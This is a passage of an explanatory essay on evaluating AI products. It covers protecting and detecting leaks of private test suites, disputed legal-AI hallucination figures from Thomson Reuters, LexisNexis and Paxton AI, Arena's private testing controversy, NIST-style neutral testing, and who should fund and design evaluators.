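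A test suite is worth little to a company that can't act on what it learns. Pereira and colleagues found that 77% of the hardest challenges involved things like data quality, redesigning processes and getting staff to change how they work. One logistics company they studied used AI to process more than 100,000 repair invoices a year. Its specialists checked thousands of the AI's outputs on top of their normal work and explained every mistake. The company also had to clear out many redundant invoice templates, and its president asked about progress every week. A competitor that obtained the specialists' explanations would still have to clear out its own templates.

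### How a suite leaks and how to protect it

Copyright may cover the wording of a test case but not the knowledge behind it, so trade secrecy is probably a suite's main legal protection. That protection generally lasts only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep the material secret, so the company has to know who can see which parts of the suite.

When a company runs its tests, the model's provider receives the prompt and documents for each case and produces the answer. The provider receives the rubric or the experts' verdicts only if the company sends them, as it does when it uses the same provider's model as the grader. To avoid this, the company can grade with a program, with people or with a model on its own computers. The test inputs may reveal little new, because the provider already handles the same kind of work every day. A rubric reveals more because it lists what the company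 considers good, though some of the same rules are probably in the prompts the provider already sees.

Contracts should deal with retention and training separately, because stored test cases can be stolen even if the provider doesn't train on them, and training on them may benefit every customer. A promise not to train may also have exceptions. PPC Land reports that when the software company HubSpot connected its customer records to Claude, the documentation stated that Anthropic would not train on the shared data except in specific instances, such as when customers chose to give feedback. An employee who uses a feedback button to explain what was wrong with an answer could therefore be sending the provider the corrections Nadella worries about. The company can ask staff to record those corrections in its own system instead.

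The company also needs the right to use what it has collected. Nadella complains that AI providers reserve the right to learn from customers' usage while restricting distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If the contract with model A's provider forbids this, the company may be unable to use years of its own traces when it switches to model B.

A company can detect some leaks by planting marked test cases. Suppose it invents 20 details, such as the name of a repair firm on a made-up invoice. For each detail it writes ten plausible names, picks one at random and puts only that one in the test case. When a new model comes out, the company asks it to choose among the ten names for each detail. A model that has never seen the cases should get about two of the 20 right, and would get seven or more right by luck only about once in 400 tries. If the company uses different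 names in the copies it gives to different suppliers, the model's answers may also show which copy leaked.

This check works only after a model has trained on the test cases, and a good result doesn't prove that the suite is safe, because a model can learn the lesson of a case without remembering its details. For example, it can learn to ask customers who were away a question before refusing them, but forget the plumber's name.

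A provider's own evaluation tools are convenient because they often already hold the traces. But the provider then also holds the company's tasks, rubrics and results, possibly including the scores of competing models. If it could see that its closest competitor had failed the company's tests, it would have little reason to offer a discount. Moving to other tools can also be a nuisance, as customers of OpenAI's hosted service found when OpenAI announced its closure. A company can use a provider's tools and still keep a master copy of its cases, rubrics and results in ordinary files that other software can read.

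Outside builders may see even more than the model's provider. Mercor (2026) describes mapping how a client's employees work by capturing their screen activity. In April, Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the attack may have exposed the methods AI labs use to train their models.

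Mercor also faces lawsuits. A summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists an allegation that it trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. These reports don't show that a client's private tests reached a competitor, but a company that hires a firm to build its tests relies on that firm's security as well as its own. The company could have outsiders write the routine cases and keep private the ones it learned from expensive failures.

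### Whether it belongs on the balance sheet

Nadella told Latent Space that a "company veteran" agent, trained on the traces of people and other agents working together, should go on the balance sheet. He was talking about trained agents, not tests, but if a test suite is one of a company's most valuable possessions, it is fair to ask whether an accountant would record it as an asset.

Under IAS 38, the international accounting standard for intangible assets, an asset must be identifiable, controlled by the company and likely to bring future economic benefits, and its cost must be reliably measurable. A private test suite could meet these conditions. It would be identifiable because the company could in principle license it separately from the rest of the business, and lower costs count as an economic benefit. Secrecy can help to establish control, so a leak would weaken the accounting case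 as well as the commercial one.

The rules are stricter for things a company makes for itself. The company has to treat research as an expense, and can record development costs as an asset only once it can show, among other things, that the project is feasible and will probably pay off. The standard also bars companies from recording brands and customer lists they built themselves, because they can't separate those costs from the cost of developing the business as a whole. An auditor might object to a suite for the same reason if experts wrote it between their normal cases. A suite bought from a builder for a fixed fee would be easier to record.

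Even then, the company would normally record the suite at cost, which for the 160 tasks is $120,000 plus the builder's fee. If the tasks were useful for only two years, the company would have to write that amount down to zero over that time. A trained agent is more like software, which companies do sometimes record, but it would raise similar questions about cost and useful life. The balance sheet is a poor guide to a suite's value, since it also leaves out some of the world's most valuable brands.

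## When a company's own tests are not enough

A law firm with five lawyers can't choose an AI research tool the way the insurer chose its model. To compare four tools on 200 legal questions, somebody would have to check 800 answers. At half an hour each, that would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one lawyer's time, and at $100 an hour it would cost $40,000. If the best tool is worth only $1,000 a year more to the firm than the one it would have picked without the test, the firm is right not to test.

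But a thousand such firms would together gain $1 million a year from the same test. The results would stay just as useful however many firms used them, and sharing them would cost almost nothing. Each firm does best if another firm pays, though, so probably none of them will. Economists call this free-riding, and because of it people publish fewer test results than would be worth paying for.

Larger firms can afford to test, but they have a reason to keep the results private. In *There is no free benchmark* (PNAS, July 2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues point out that two law firms that would benefit from the same tool probably compete for the same clients. If ten large firms each ran the $40,000 test in private, they would spend $400,000 in total to learn much the same thing, and the small firms would still not have the results.

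Sellers have the money and skill to test their products, but they also choose what to publish. A seller can pick tasks that suit its product, report an average that hides a weak area, or test a version that customers never get. Guha and colleagues recall that Google used an unusual prompting method to raise its Gemini model's score on a general-knowledge test, then claimed that Gemini had beaten GPT-4. When both models were tested under the same conditions, GPT-4 scored higher.

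Even a conscientious seller can't foresee every use of its product. In the FAR.AI talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre says that AI companies have great testing teams, but about a billion people now use these systems, in many languages that perhaps nobody on those teams speaks fluently.

The people with most at stake may never see any test results. A client doesn't know how often the lawyer's research tool invents a rule, and the insurer's customers don't know how often its letters wrongly refuse a claim. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) reports over 1,700 legal cases involving hallucinated facts, cases or laws. That count can't show which products make these errors most often, which a client would need to know.

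### What makes a market legible

Guha and colleagues call a market legible if the public can see test results for its commonly used products. A market can fail this standard because the results are missing, wrong, or based on tasks unlike the real work. It also helps if buyers know enough to interpret a score, and here the paper contrasts law firms with hospitals, which have advanced IT departments.

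Legibility is different from explaining a model's inner workings. Researchers can measure how often a model's answers are right even if they have no idea why it gave them. The paper compares this with drug testing, since nobody can tell whether a drug is safe just from its molecular structure. Legibility is also different from openness about how a company builds its product. A seller could describe its training data and quality checks at length without giving a buyer any idea of the error rate.

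Evaluations that outsiders can read are especially hard to produce in law. Lawyers have to grade most of the output by hand, and they can reasonably disagree about whether a brief is persuasive. Whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on where the patient lives, but the right answer to a question about eviction can differ between neighbouring counties and change the next year, so in principle somebody would have to test an eviction chatbot for every county, every year.

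The paper makes an argument without data of its own, and it doesn't estimate how much buyers lose by choosing badly. The authors disclose some commercial ties. Christopher Manning advises language-model companies and is a partner in a venture capital firm, and Neel Guha has consulted for Casetext, a legal AI company that Thomson Reuters later bought. Academics would also benefit from the paper's recommendation to fund more academic testing. But its two main examples can be checked against the original documents, and both are more complicated than its short account suggests.

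### Two error rates for one Thomson Reuters product

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both now sell AI tools that search their legal databases and write an answer with citations. They advertised these tools as a remedy for hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims. Manning and Daniel Ho co-wrote both this paper and the PNAS paper.

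The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't later drop the ones that gave dull results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Another 70 depended on the time or the jurisdiction, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They pasted each question into each product and graded the answers by hand. An extra grader, who marked 48 of the answers without seeing the first verdicts, agreed with those verdicts 85% of the time (kappa 0.77).

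They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. This definition covers more than invented cases. When asked about repaying a fraudulent loan, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research cited a real Supreme Court decision but stated the opposite of what the court had held. A lawyer would have to read the decision to notice the error.

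Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of the questions, answered 42% accurately, and gave incomplete answers to the rest. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated about half as often and answered 65% accurately.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests from the researchers for access to its Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only its narrower product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company then objected, in its *AI on Trial*, that this product is designed to search only its own library of practical guides. It granted access to the Westlaw tool after the first results came out.

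Thomson Reuters responded to the Westlaw results by saying that its own tests showed an accuracy of "approximately 90% based on how our customers use it". The PNAS paper restates this as an internal error rate of 10% and notes that the company had never disclosed such a figure before. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled any disagreements. The procedure sounds careful, but the company's reply included neither the questions nor the grading rules.

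Comparing 33% with 10% understates the gap. Thomson Reuters reported accuracy, and the matching figure in the study is 42%, so 58% of answers were wrong or incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, the tool hallucinated in 44% of the remaining ones.

Chance can't explain this, because with 202 questions the 95% interval around 33% runs from roughly 27% to 40%. Thomson Reuters suggested that the study had included types of question its customers rarely or never ask. These are most likely the questions with false premises and those about simple facts, 52 in all. But the tool hallucinated on about 67 questions, so even if it had failed on all 52 of these, it would still have failed on about 15 of the other 150, or 10%. It often handled the false premises well, so its error rate on the other questions must have been higher than 10%.

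The remaining questions may still have been harder than the ones customers ask, because the researchers meant them to be challenging. The graders may also have applied different standards. Magesh and colleagues describe an interview in which a Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and laws. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, and a grader who overlooked single false sentences in otherwise useful answers would report far fewer errors than the researchers did.

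The researchers warn that 33% is not an estimate of the error rate in everyday use, because only the sellers know what lawyers ask. Guha and colleagues doubt that even the sellers always know, since confidentiality rules can stop sellers from seeing how clients use a tool. To estimate the everyday error rate, an outsider would need a random sample of real questions and published rules for grading the answers. Thomson Reuters said in its reply that it saw "a clear need for third-party evaluation" and proposed a consortium with the Stanford team.

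LexisNexis was more selective about the same study. In the full headline of its article *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it claimed that the tool did so at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. That is true of Ask Practical Law AI, which was accurate on about 20% of the questions, but Lexis+ AI was about one and a half times as accurate as the Westlaw tool. But LexisNexis also said that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate than the researchers had found, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*.

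### Paxton AI's 94%

The study led other sellers to publish accuracy figures, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Paxton Hits 94% Accuracy On Stanford GenAI Benchmark* (2024). Paxton AI, which sells research and drafting tools to lawyers, announced "94%+ accuracy" on a different Stanford test of legal hallucination.

The 93.82% figure in Paxton AI's own table excludes every question the tool declined to answer. Of 1,600 answers, 83.3% were correct, 5.3% contained hallucinations and 11.4% were refusals. The 83.3% slightly understates the tool's performance, because a refusal was one of the right responses to some trick questions. The questions were also fairly easy. The Stanford researchers had described 14 tasks, but their public data file left out the six hardest, and Paxton dropped three more of the tasks in the file. The eight it kept included checking whether a case exists and naming the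 court that heard it.

Guha and colleagues quote Paxton AI's headline but criticise it for a test that Paxton used on a different product. The test they describe asks whether one case explicitly overruled another, and they report that even a "bag-of-words" model, which counts words and ignores their order, gets a nearly perfect score. Paxton used a test of this kind for its citator, a tool that warns lawyers when a case may no longer be good law. The citator also scored 94%, on 2,400 examples, which may explain the mix-up.

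The criticism of the citator's score is fair, and the test's name makes the problem worse. Paxton called it the "Stanford Casehold" benchmark. *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021) introduced the CaseHOLD test, which has more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions about what courts decided, in response to a suspicion that existing legal tests were too easy. A simple model scored only 0.4 out of 1 on it. So a lawyer who looked up the name would have found a much harder test than the one the citator seems to have been tested on. The citator scored 86% on Paxton's own set of cases, which lawyers had reviewed, and in this instance that internal test was probably a better guide than the one named after Stanford.

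In a 2025 press release, Paxton AI reported that the judges of an industry award had singled out its 94% score on hallucinations, and Paxton AI's *The Leading AI Solution for Attorneys* was still advertising the score in March 2026.

Paxton published its method and a full table of results, so a careful reader can work out the 83.3% figure. Thomson Reuters published a single number that may well be accurate, but nobody outside the company can check it.

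### What happened when outsiders tried again

Vals AI, the testing firm that measured models on SWE-bench Verified, has since run two comparisons of legal AI products. The first, published in February 2025, covered tasks such as summarising documents and included Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. LexisNexis withdrew, explaining that a product upgrade had made the results "out-of-date and inaccurate", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). The explanation is convenient for LexisNexis, but product changes do make testing difficult. Magesh and colleagues had noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during their study.

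Vals AI covered legal research in a second report, in October 2025. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* lists ChatGPT and three smaller products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, which all answered 200 questions on US law. Counsel Stack did best. The AI tools were more accurate than the lawyers overall, but Legal Cheek notes that the lawyers were nine points ahead on the more complex questions.

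None of the market leaders appeared in the results of Vals AI's legal research benchmark. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part and gave no reason. A third large company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major seller, presumably vLex, took the test and then did not want its results made public.

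vLex's explanation was that the test didn't suit tools built for large organisations. There may be something in this, since each product got every question cold, with no follow-up. But if a seller can see its results before deciding whether to publish them, the published table will tend to leave out the bad ones. A buyer might treat a missing product as a weak one, but that doesn't help much when all three leaders are missing and the buyer has to choose among them.

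More than a year after Thomson Reuters called for outside evaluation, the Vals reports still had no score for the company's Westlaw research tool. When Thomson Reuters launched its own model, Thomson, in August 2026, the announcement relied partly on professors who had tried it. One of them had compared Thomson with ChatGPT and Claude on questions from a tax course. All three answered correctly. The professor preferred Thomson's responses overall, a judgment that may be right but that comes from someone the company chose to quote.

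The developers of general models have also tried to limit what outsiders publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. A developer can have good reasons to keep a security flaw or a training method unpublished. But if it can also veto an unflattering score, readers should treat the published scores as a selection that may leave out poor results.

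Outsiders can more easily test models that anyone can pay to use. In November 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 of them as a first source of help for people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that the models were better at explaining the law than at referring people to the right local service, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria. A tenant facing eviction is in no position to test for this, and law firms would have little reason to do it for them. Guha and colleagues would prioritize such tools when money for testing is short.

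### The case against outside evaluation

Some people in the industry think outsiders are the wrong judges. In an August 2026 TechRadar opinion piece, *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, Wang argues that what counts as good differs from one product to the next and depends on long series of interactions. An outside test might score each answer highly but miss that the system had forgotten a preference, which annoyed the user enough to leave two weeks later. Only the company that runs the product sees that happen. Wang concludes that a company's definition of success may be its most important intellectual property, and that companies can't outsource it.

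Wang is co-founder and chief operating officer of Kaon AI, and an AI company gains if customers accept its own measure of success. The essay gives no figures on how many companies skip outside evaluation or how their products perform afterwards.

The point about long interactions is a good one, because none of the legal tests described above would detect a tool that slowly loses track of a case over a month. But Wang's preferred evidence, such as whether users come back, can't reveal mistakes that users don't notice. A lawyer who never finds out that the tool got a Supreme Court decision backwards will happily use it again. Thomson Reuters reported that customers called its research tool "a game-changer" even when they had found inaccuracies in it. They may have been right about the time it saved, but their enthusiasm doesn't measure its error rate.

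Wang's main targets also differ from the evaluators that Guha and colleagues want. Wang names LangSmith, Arize and Weights & Biases, which sell software for developers to record and score what their own systems do. A company could replace all three with its own software, as Wang recommends, and its customers would still have no way to check its claims.

In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar share Wang's low opinion of generic benchmarks. They cite Devin, a coding agent that scored impressively on SWE-bench but got stuck in slow, error-prone loops when people gave it complex problems. They want companies to treat evaluation as product testing. Engineers would test each workflow before release and during use, and adjust the tests to the risk the company can accept.

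Unlike Wang, Rumman Chowdhury and Mala Kumar don't expect companies to manage evaluation alone. They argue that good evaluation needs its own infrastructure: sound experimental design, a wide range of users and experts to invent test scenarios, and data from real use. They have an interest in this too, since Chowdhury founded a company that is building such infrastructure and Kumar is interim head of the non-profit from which it grew. Both organisations are called Humane Intelligence.

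Shared infrastructure would make private tests cheaper, which could help the five-lawyer firm. It would save less on grading, because a lawyer would still have to read the answers. It would help outsiders understand the market only if somebody also published the results.

### Which test answers which question

Wang and Guha and colleagues mostly disagree because they have different questions in mind.

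| Question | Private test | Neutral test |
|---|---|---|
| Will this product do our work to our standard? | Yes | Only roughly |
| Did our latest change improve our system? | Yes | No |
| Is the seller's accuracy claim true? | Only for our own questions | Yes, with enough access |
| How do the main products compare? | Only those we can afford to test | Yes, if they are all included |
| Does it work for people who can't test it? | No | Yes |

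The first two questions depend on things outsiders don't have. No neutral evaluator would have known about the insurer's unwritten rule on empty houses, and a product that came first in a public comparison could break that rule in every letter.

A company can't answer the last three from its own files. If a law firm finds that a tool is right 80% of the time on the firm's questions, that doesn't refute a seller who claims 90% across all customers, because the firm's questions might be harder. Testing the claim would require questions from many customers, and a seller is more likely to give those to a neutral body than to one customer who is negotiating over price.

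A neutral comparison can also reduce the work a private test requires. If it ruled out two of the four research tools, the five-lawyer firm would have 400 answers to check instead of 800.

Private and neutral tests compete for the same experts. A senior lawyer who spends 400 hours grading answers for a public comparison can't spend them on the firm's own tests, and the firm's rivals get the results for free. Guha and colleagues expect law firms to lose interest in joint testing as they hire more AI staff of their own. If they are right, the spread of private testing will make neutral testing harder, because the firms with the best graders will have the least need for shared results, and the small firms that rely on those results most have few experts to lend.

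If a company gives a test case to a public benchmark, contamination can spoil that case for the company's own tests. The company could limit this loss by contributing only routine cases.

Large buyers could also help without giving up any experts or cases. A firm that spends millions on legal research could renew only if the seller agrees to enter its product in the next neutral comparison and have the results published, whatever they are. The firm's competitors would also benefit, which gives it less reason to bother, but the clause would be easy to write. The comparison would also let the firm check products it hasn't bought, which its own suite can't do.

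## How to set up an evaluator that buyers can trust

The five-lawyer firm can rely on someone else's comparison of legal research tools only if it trusts whoever made it. Guha and colleagues break such a comparison into six choices: the task, the test data, the procedure, the measurements, the systems covered, and how much to publish. A seller that controls any one of these can improve its score without reporting a false number.

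### How a seller could bend each choice

A seller whose tool summarises documents well but researches badly would want the evaluator to test summarising. Even an accurate score on that test would mislead a lawyer who wanted help with research. To prevent this, the evaluator can ask lawyers what they use these tools for and settle the list of tasks before it talks to any seller.

Two tests of the same task can give very different scores if one uses harder examples. A seller could raise its score by choosing questions about the areas of law that its database covers best. The fairest test data would be a random sample of lawyers' real questions. Confidentiality rules stop law firms from sharing many of these, so the evaluator may have to ask lawyers to write similar ones.

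The procedure matters because an AI tool can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a tool has a 70% chance of being right on each attempt at any question. With three attempts per question, it scores 97% if the tester counts the best one, but 34% if all three have to be right. The evaluator should fix the number of attempts, the settings and the prompts in advance, and run the test itself.

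An average can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Guha and colleagues cite an AI model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Given one random patient with the condition and one without, it rated the first as more likely to have it 87% of the time. For patients without a chest drain, who had not yet been treated, the figure was 77%. A legal evaluator should likewise report results by area of law and by jurisdiction. It should choose these groups before seeing any scores and include enough questions in each.

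A seller can also submit a version for testing that customers never get. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test. The evaluator can guard against this by testing the product through an ordinary customer account, perhaps one borrowed from a law firm, since sellers offer many legal tools only to firms. The evaluator also has to decide whose products to test. Testing only the most popular ones saves money, but it denies a small seller the chance to show that its product is better.

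The last choice is how much to publish. The evaluator could publish the grading rules and a sample of questions so that outsiders can check its work. To limit contamination, it could keep the rest private and replace the questions it has released.

Guha and colleagues also rate how well different groups would make each choice. They expect sellers to do badly on all six. They expect buyers to do well on test data, procedure and measurements, because buyers know the real work, and public bodies to do well on tasks, systems and openness, because they are supposed to serve everyone. They expect academics to do well on procedure and measurements. These ratings are judgements, but if they are right, buyers and public bodies could cover all six choices between them.

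### What happened at Chatbot Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, shows its users two answers from unnamed AI models and asks which is better. It ranks the models by these votes, and AI companies often cite the ranking in their marketing.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena had an undisclosed policy of letting a few preferred developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received about 30%. Developers can use this data to tune their models to the voters' taste.

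The two sides disagree about how much the private tests help. In the study's simulation, picking the best of 20 versions gained 100 points. A rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, simulated 50 identical versions and put the gain at about 10 points.

The gain from picking the best version depends on how much the versions' scores vary. The best of 20 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation of about 54 points would therefore produce a gain of 100 points, while a standard deviation of 5 would produce a gain of about nine. The rebuttal considered identical versions, whose scores differ only through luck in the votes, so it was bound to find a small effect. But a developer that enters 27 versions presumably makes them different, to find out what voters like. The winner may then lead because it is better or because its style is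 friendlier.

Arena replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, and argued that the advantage from choosing the best-scoring version soon vanishes as new votes come in. New votes do remove an advantage that came from luck, but not one that came from a style voters keep liking. Willison objected that Arena's first response did not address the main problem, that a developer could enter dozens of versions and quietly withdraw the ones that did badly. Guha and colleagues add that the version Meta used on Arena differed from the one it released.

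Arena promised to state publicly that all developers may test several versions, and to mark the models it retires. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would also label the score "provisional" until the released model received 2,000 new votes. With these changes, Arena would treat developers more equally, but developers could still test privately, and Arena would not have to publish the scores of the versions they drop.

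### An agency, a consortium or a grant

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a stricter rule in its tests of face recognition software, which began in 1994. Under the 2021 version of NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a developer can withdraw only before NIST receives its software. After that, NIST publishes all the results under the developer's name.

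Guha and colleagues use this test as the model for an evaluator with a large budget. They would set up a consortium with about a tenth of that budget, and give research grants with a tenth of the consortium's. They give no dollar figures, but if a grant paid for the $40,000 comparison of four legal tools, a consortium would have about $400,000 and an agency about $4 million.

| | Agency | Consortium | Grant |
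|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Mainly the buyers who join | A foundation or public funder |
| Who writes the tests | The agency | Academics and buyers' experts | The researchers |
| Who must take part | Nobody, but customers may insist | Nobody | Nobody, and sellers may refuse access |
| What it publishes | Every result, by name | Results, perhaps to members first | Usually the results and the whole test |
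| Illustrative cost for legal tools | $4 million | $400,000 | $40,000 |

NIST runs the developers' software on its own computers, using photographs that the developers don't have. It limits developers to one entry every four months on the main tracks, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page, so nobody can try 27 versions in a few weeks. Entry is free, and the government pays for the testing. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, supported a 2024 test on video, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024).

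No law requires developers to enter NIST's facial recognition tests, but their customers often do. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and sometimes an explicit requirement. This helps explain why the tests cover so much of the market. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs for a 2019 report on differences between demographic groups. By contrast, Vals AI's legal research comparison had no results for any of the three market leaders.

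The face test has weaknesses too. NIST's agreement doesn't require the software to be on sale, so a developer can enter a version that no customer uses. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* notes that some observers think the results reflect performance in a laboratory better than in the real world. The tests also depend on public money, which can stop. Biometric Update's *Biometrics identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate* reports that NIST suspended them during the 2025 government shutdown, and companies that had timed product launches to new results had to wait. The industry wants the test to continue. In a 2021 letter, the Security Industry Association (SIA) urged full public funding for it and asked NIST to test cloud-based software as well, because government agencies often use it.

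A legal version would be harder to run. A computer can grade millions of answers about whether two photographs show the same person, because each answer is either right or wrong, but lawyers have to read each answer about the law. A legal research tool also usually runs on the seller's computers and searches the seller's database, so the seller receives every question during the test, and the questions may no longer be secret the next time.

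Guha and colleagues model their legal consortium on MLPerf, which researchers and large companies set up in 2018 to measure how fast different hardware runs machine learning. In the legal consortium, public bodies would choose the tasks and academics would design the procedure. Law firms would provide money, as well as lawyers to write questions and grade answers, and developers would help with technical problems. Bar associations could count the grading towards lawyers' required continuing education.

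Firms could free-ride by using the consortium's results without joining. To give them a reason to join, the consortium might show the results to members first, but a long delay would leave everyone else with scores for old versions. The fee is also a problem for small firms. Twenty members sharing $400,000 equally would each pay $20,000, and the five-lawyer firm would gain only $1,000 a year from a better choice. If large firms pay more, they will probably want more say, and the tests may end up covering corporate deals instead of evictions. Giving each member one vote on the tasks would help, if the large firms agreed to it.

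Grants suit a single narrow question, such as how well two chatbots explain tenants' rights. The researchers usually have no stake in the result. But journals tend to expect them to publish the whole test, and the published questions can then end up in models' training data. Researchers also get less credit for repeating a test on new versions than for inventing one, although buyers need the repeats. A funder could deal with both problems by paying for three yearly rounds of testing in advance and agreeing that some questions stay private until the last round.

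### Who should pay the evaluator

Credit ratings are the usual example of the risk in letting sellers pay for evaluations. Rating agencies such as Moody's once charged investors for bond ratings. In the 1970s they began charging bond issuers instead. One common explanation is that they switched partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. An issuer could then take its business to a more generous agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. Their statistical models were also poor, so payment by issuers was probably not the only cause.

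Car safety ratings show that an evaluator can take some money from sellers without harm. European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups back Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. A carmaker can pay for a test of its own model, but Euro NCAP decides what the test involves and how many stars the car gets. The carmaker can't shop around for an easier Euro NCAP rating, the way bond issuers could with credit ratings.

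AI evaluators have no shared rules on conflicts of interest. fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* contrasts them with financial auditors, who may not audit a company in which they have a financial stake. It quotes Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, who says that people will always suspect bias in a "pay-for-play business" and wants independent accreditors to check the evaluators. In the same article, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence says that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" for now.

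Arena has become a large business by selling to the companies it ranks. Its press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* says that AI labs and other companies pay it for evaluations, and that it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI. The paid service began in September 2025. By June, The Next Web (2026) was reporting annualised revenue of $100 million, up from $30 million in December. Arena's customers pay for what they use, so next year's revenue could be much lower.

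According to the research firm Sacra, Arena's price depends on the number of contests, votes and prompts, so Arena earns more when developers test more. It would also lose money if it angered a large customer. This doesn't show that payments affect the public ranking. According to its policy, Arena has released its ranking code and data from the site so anyone can audit the results. An audit could catch calculation errors, but it might not reveal model versions that a developer tested and withdrew.

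Buyers should ask any evaluator, including Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, how much of its revenue comes from the companies it ranks and whether those companies can stop it from publishing a result. If an evaluator of legal AI products needs sellers' money, it could charge all of them the same fee before the test and publish every score. A seller could still refuse to enter, so the evaluator should have enough money from buyers or the public to test the leading products without the sellers' help.

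### Whether sellers should know what is on the test

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still lead sellers to build the wrong thing. If sellers know which tasks the test covers, they have a reason to neglect everything else, even if they never see the questions. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with game theory.

In this theoretical model, an evaluator wants AI models to be good at everything people need, weighted by how often they need it, but it knows only some of those needs. A developer may know others. The evaluator announces how it will pick tasks and score them, and the developer builds whichever model it expects to score highest. The evaluator then runs the test.

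Suppose the evaluator knows that people ask legal chatbots about contracts and wills, and the developer has noticed that they also ask about evictions. If the evaluator announces a fixed test on contracts and wills, the developer gains nothing by working on evictions. Truong and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator doesn't know every need, no fixed, published test can guarantee the best model for the public.

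Now suppose the evaluator says only that it will draw one task at random from a private list. The developer can't be sure that evictions aren't on the list, so it has a reason to improve the chatbot's answers about them, even if the evaluator never thought of the subject.

The main theorem limits how far the developer's model can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ 4 × B × d

B is the largest possible difference between two models on a single task. The distance d measures how far the mix of tasks the developer expects is from the mix people need. If people need 50% contracts, 30% wills and 20% evictions, and the developer expects 55%, 35% and 10%, then d is 0.10, because 10% of the expected mix is assigned to the wrong tasks. The shortfall is then at most 0.4 × B. If the developer's expectations are right, there is no shortfall. The shortfall can never be larger than B, so the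 theorem gives no useful limit once d reaches 0.25.

The secret also leaks out. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, and there are N possible tasks, the limit becomes:

4 × B × kt / (kt + N)

This version assumes that the developer knows all N tasks and starts with accurate expectations. With 400 possible tasks, the guarantee is useful for 33 rounds if the evaluator reveals four tasks per round, but for only four rounds if it reveals 32.

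However, using few tasks makes the scores noisy. Truong and colleagues offer a formula for balancing the two problems. With 400 possible tasks, an evaluator that corrects 10% of its task mix each round, and scores that vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the formula recommends about two tasks per round. The standard error of a product's average score would then be about 21 points, which is far too large for a buyer comparing two good products. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fully account for the practical problems noise causes.

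Adding new kinds of task is a better solution for buyers. If the evaluator keeps finding gaps in the test, for example from users' complaints, and adds tasks to fill them, what the developer has learned about the test goes out of date. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a public test of knowledge and reasoning. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating the test slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default. Updating is slow because it takes effort, and HELM, a collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

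The argument for secrecy depends on what developers believe. If a developer correctly guesses that the evaluator has never heard of evictions, it will ignore them even if the list is secret. The model also assumes that developers care only about their test score. Real developers also hear from customers, so they would probably do some work on evictions anyway. A legal evaluator could announce that it may ask anything a practising lawyer might ask, and publish the exact mix of tasks with the results.

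### Who decides what counts as a good answer

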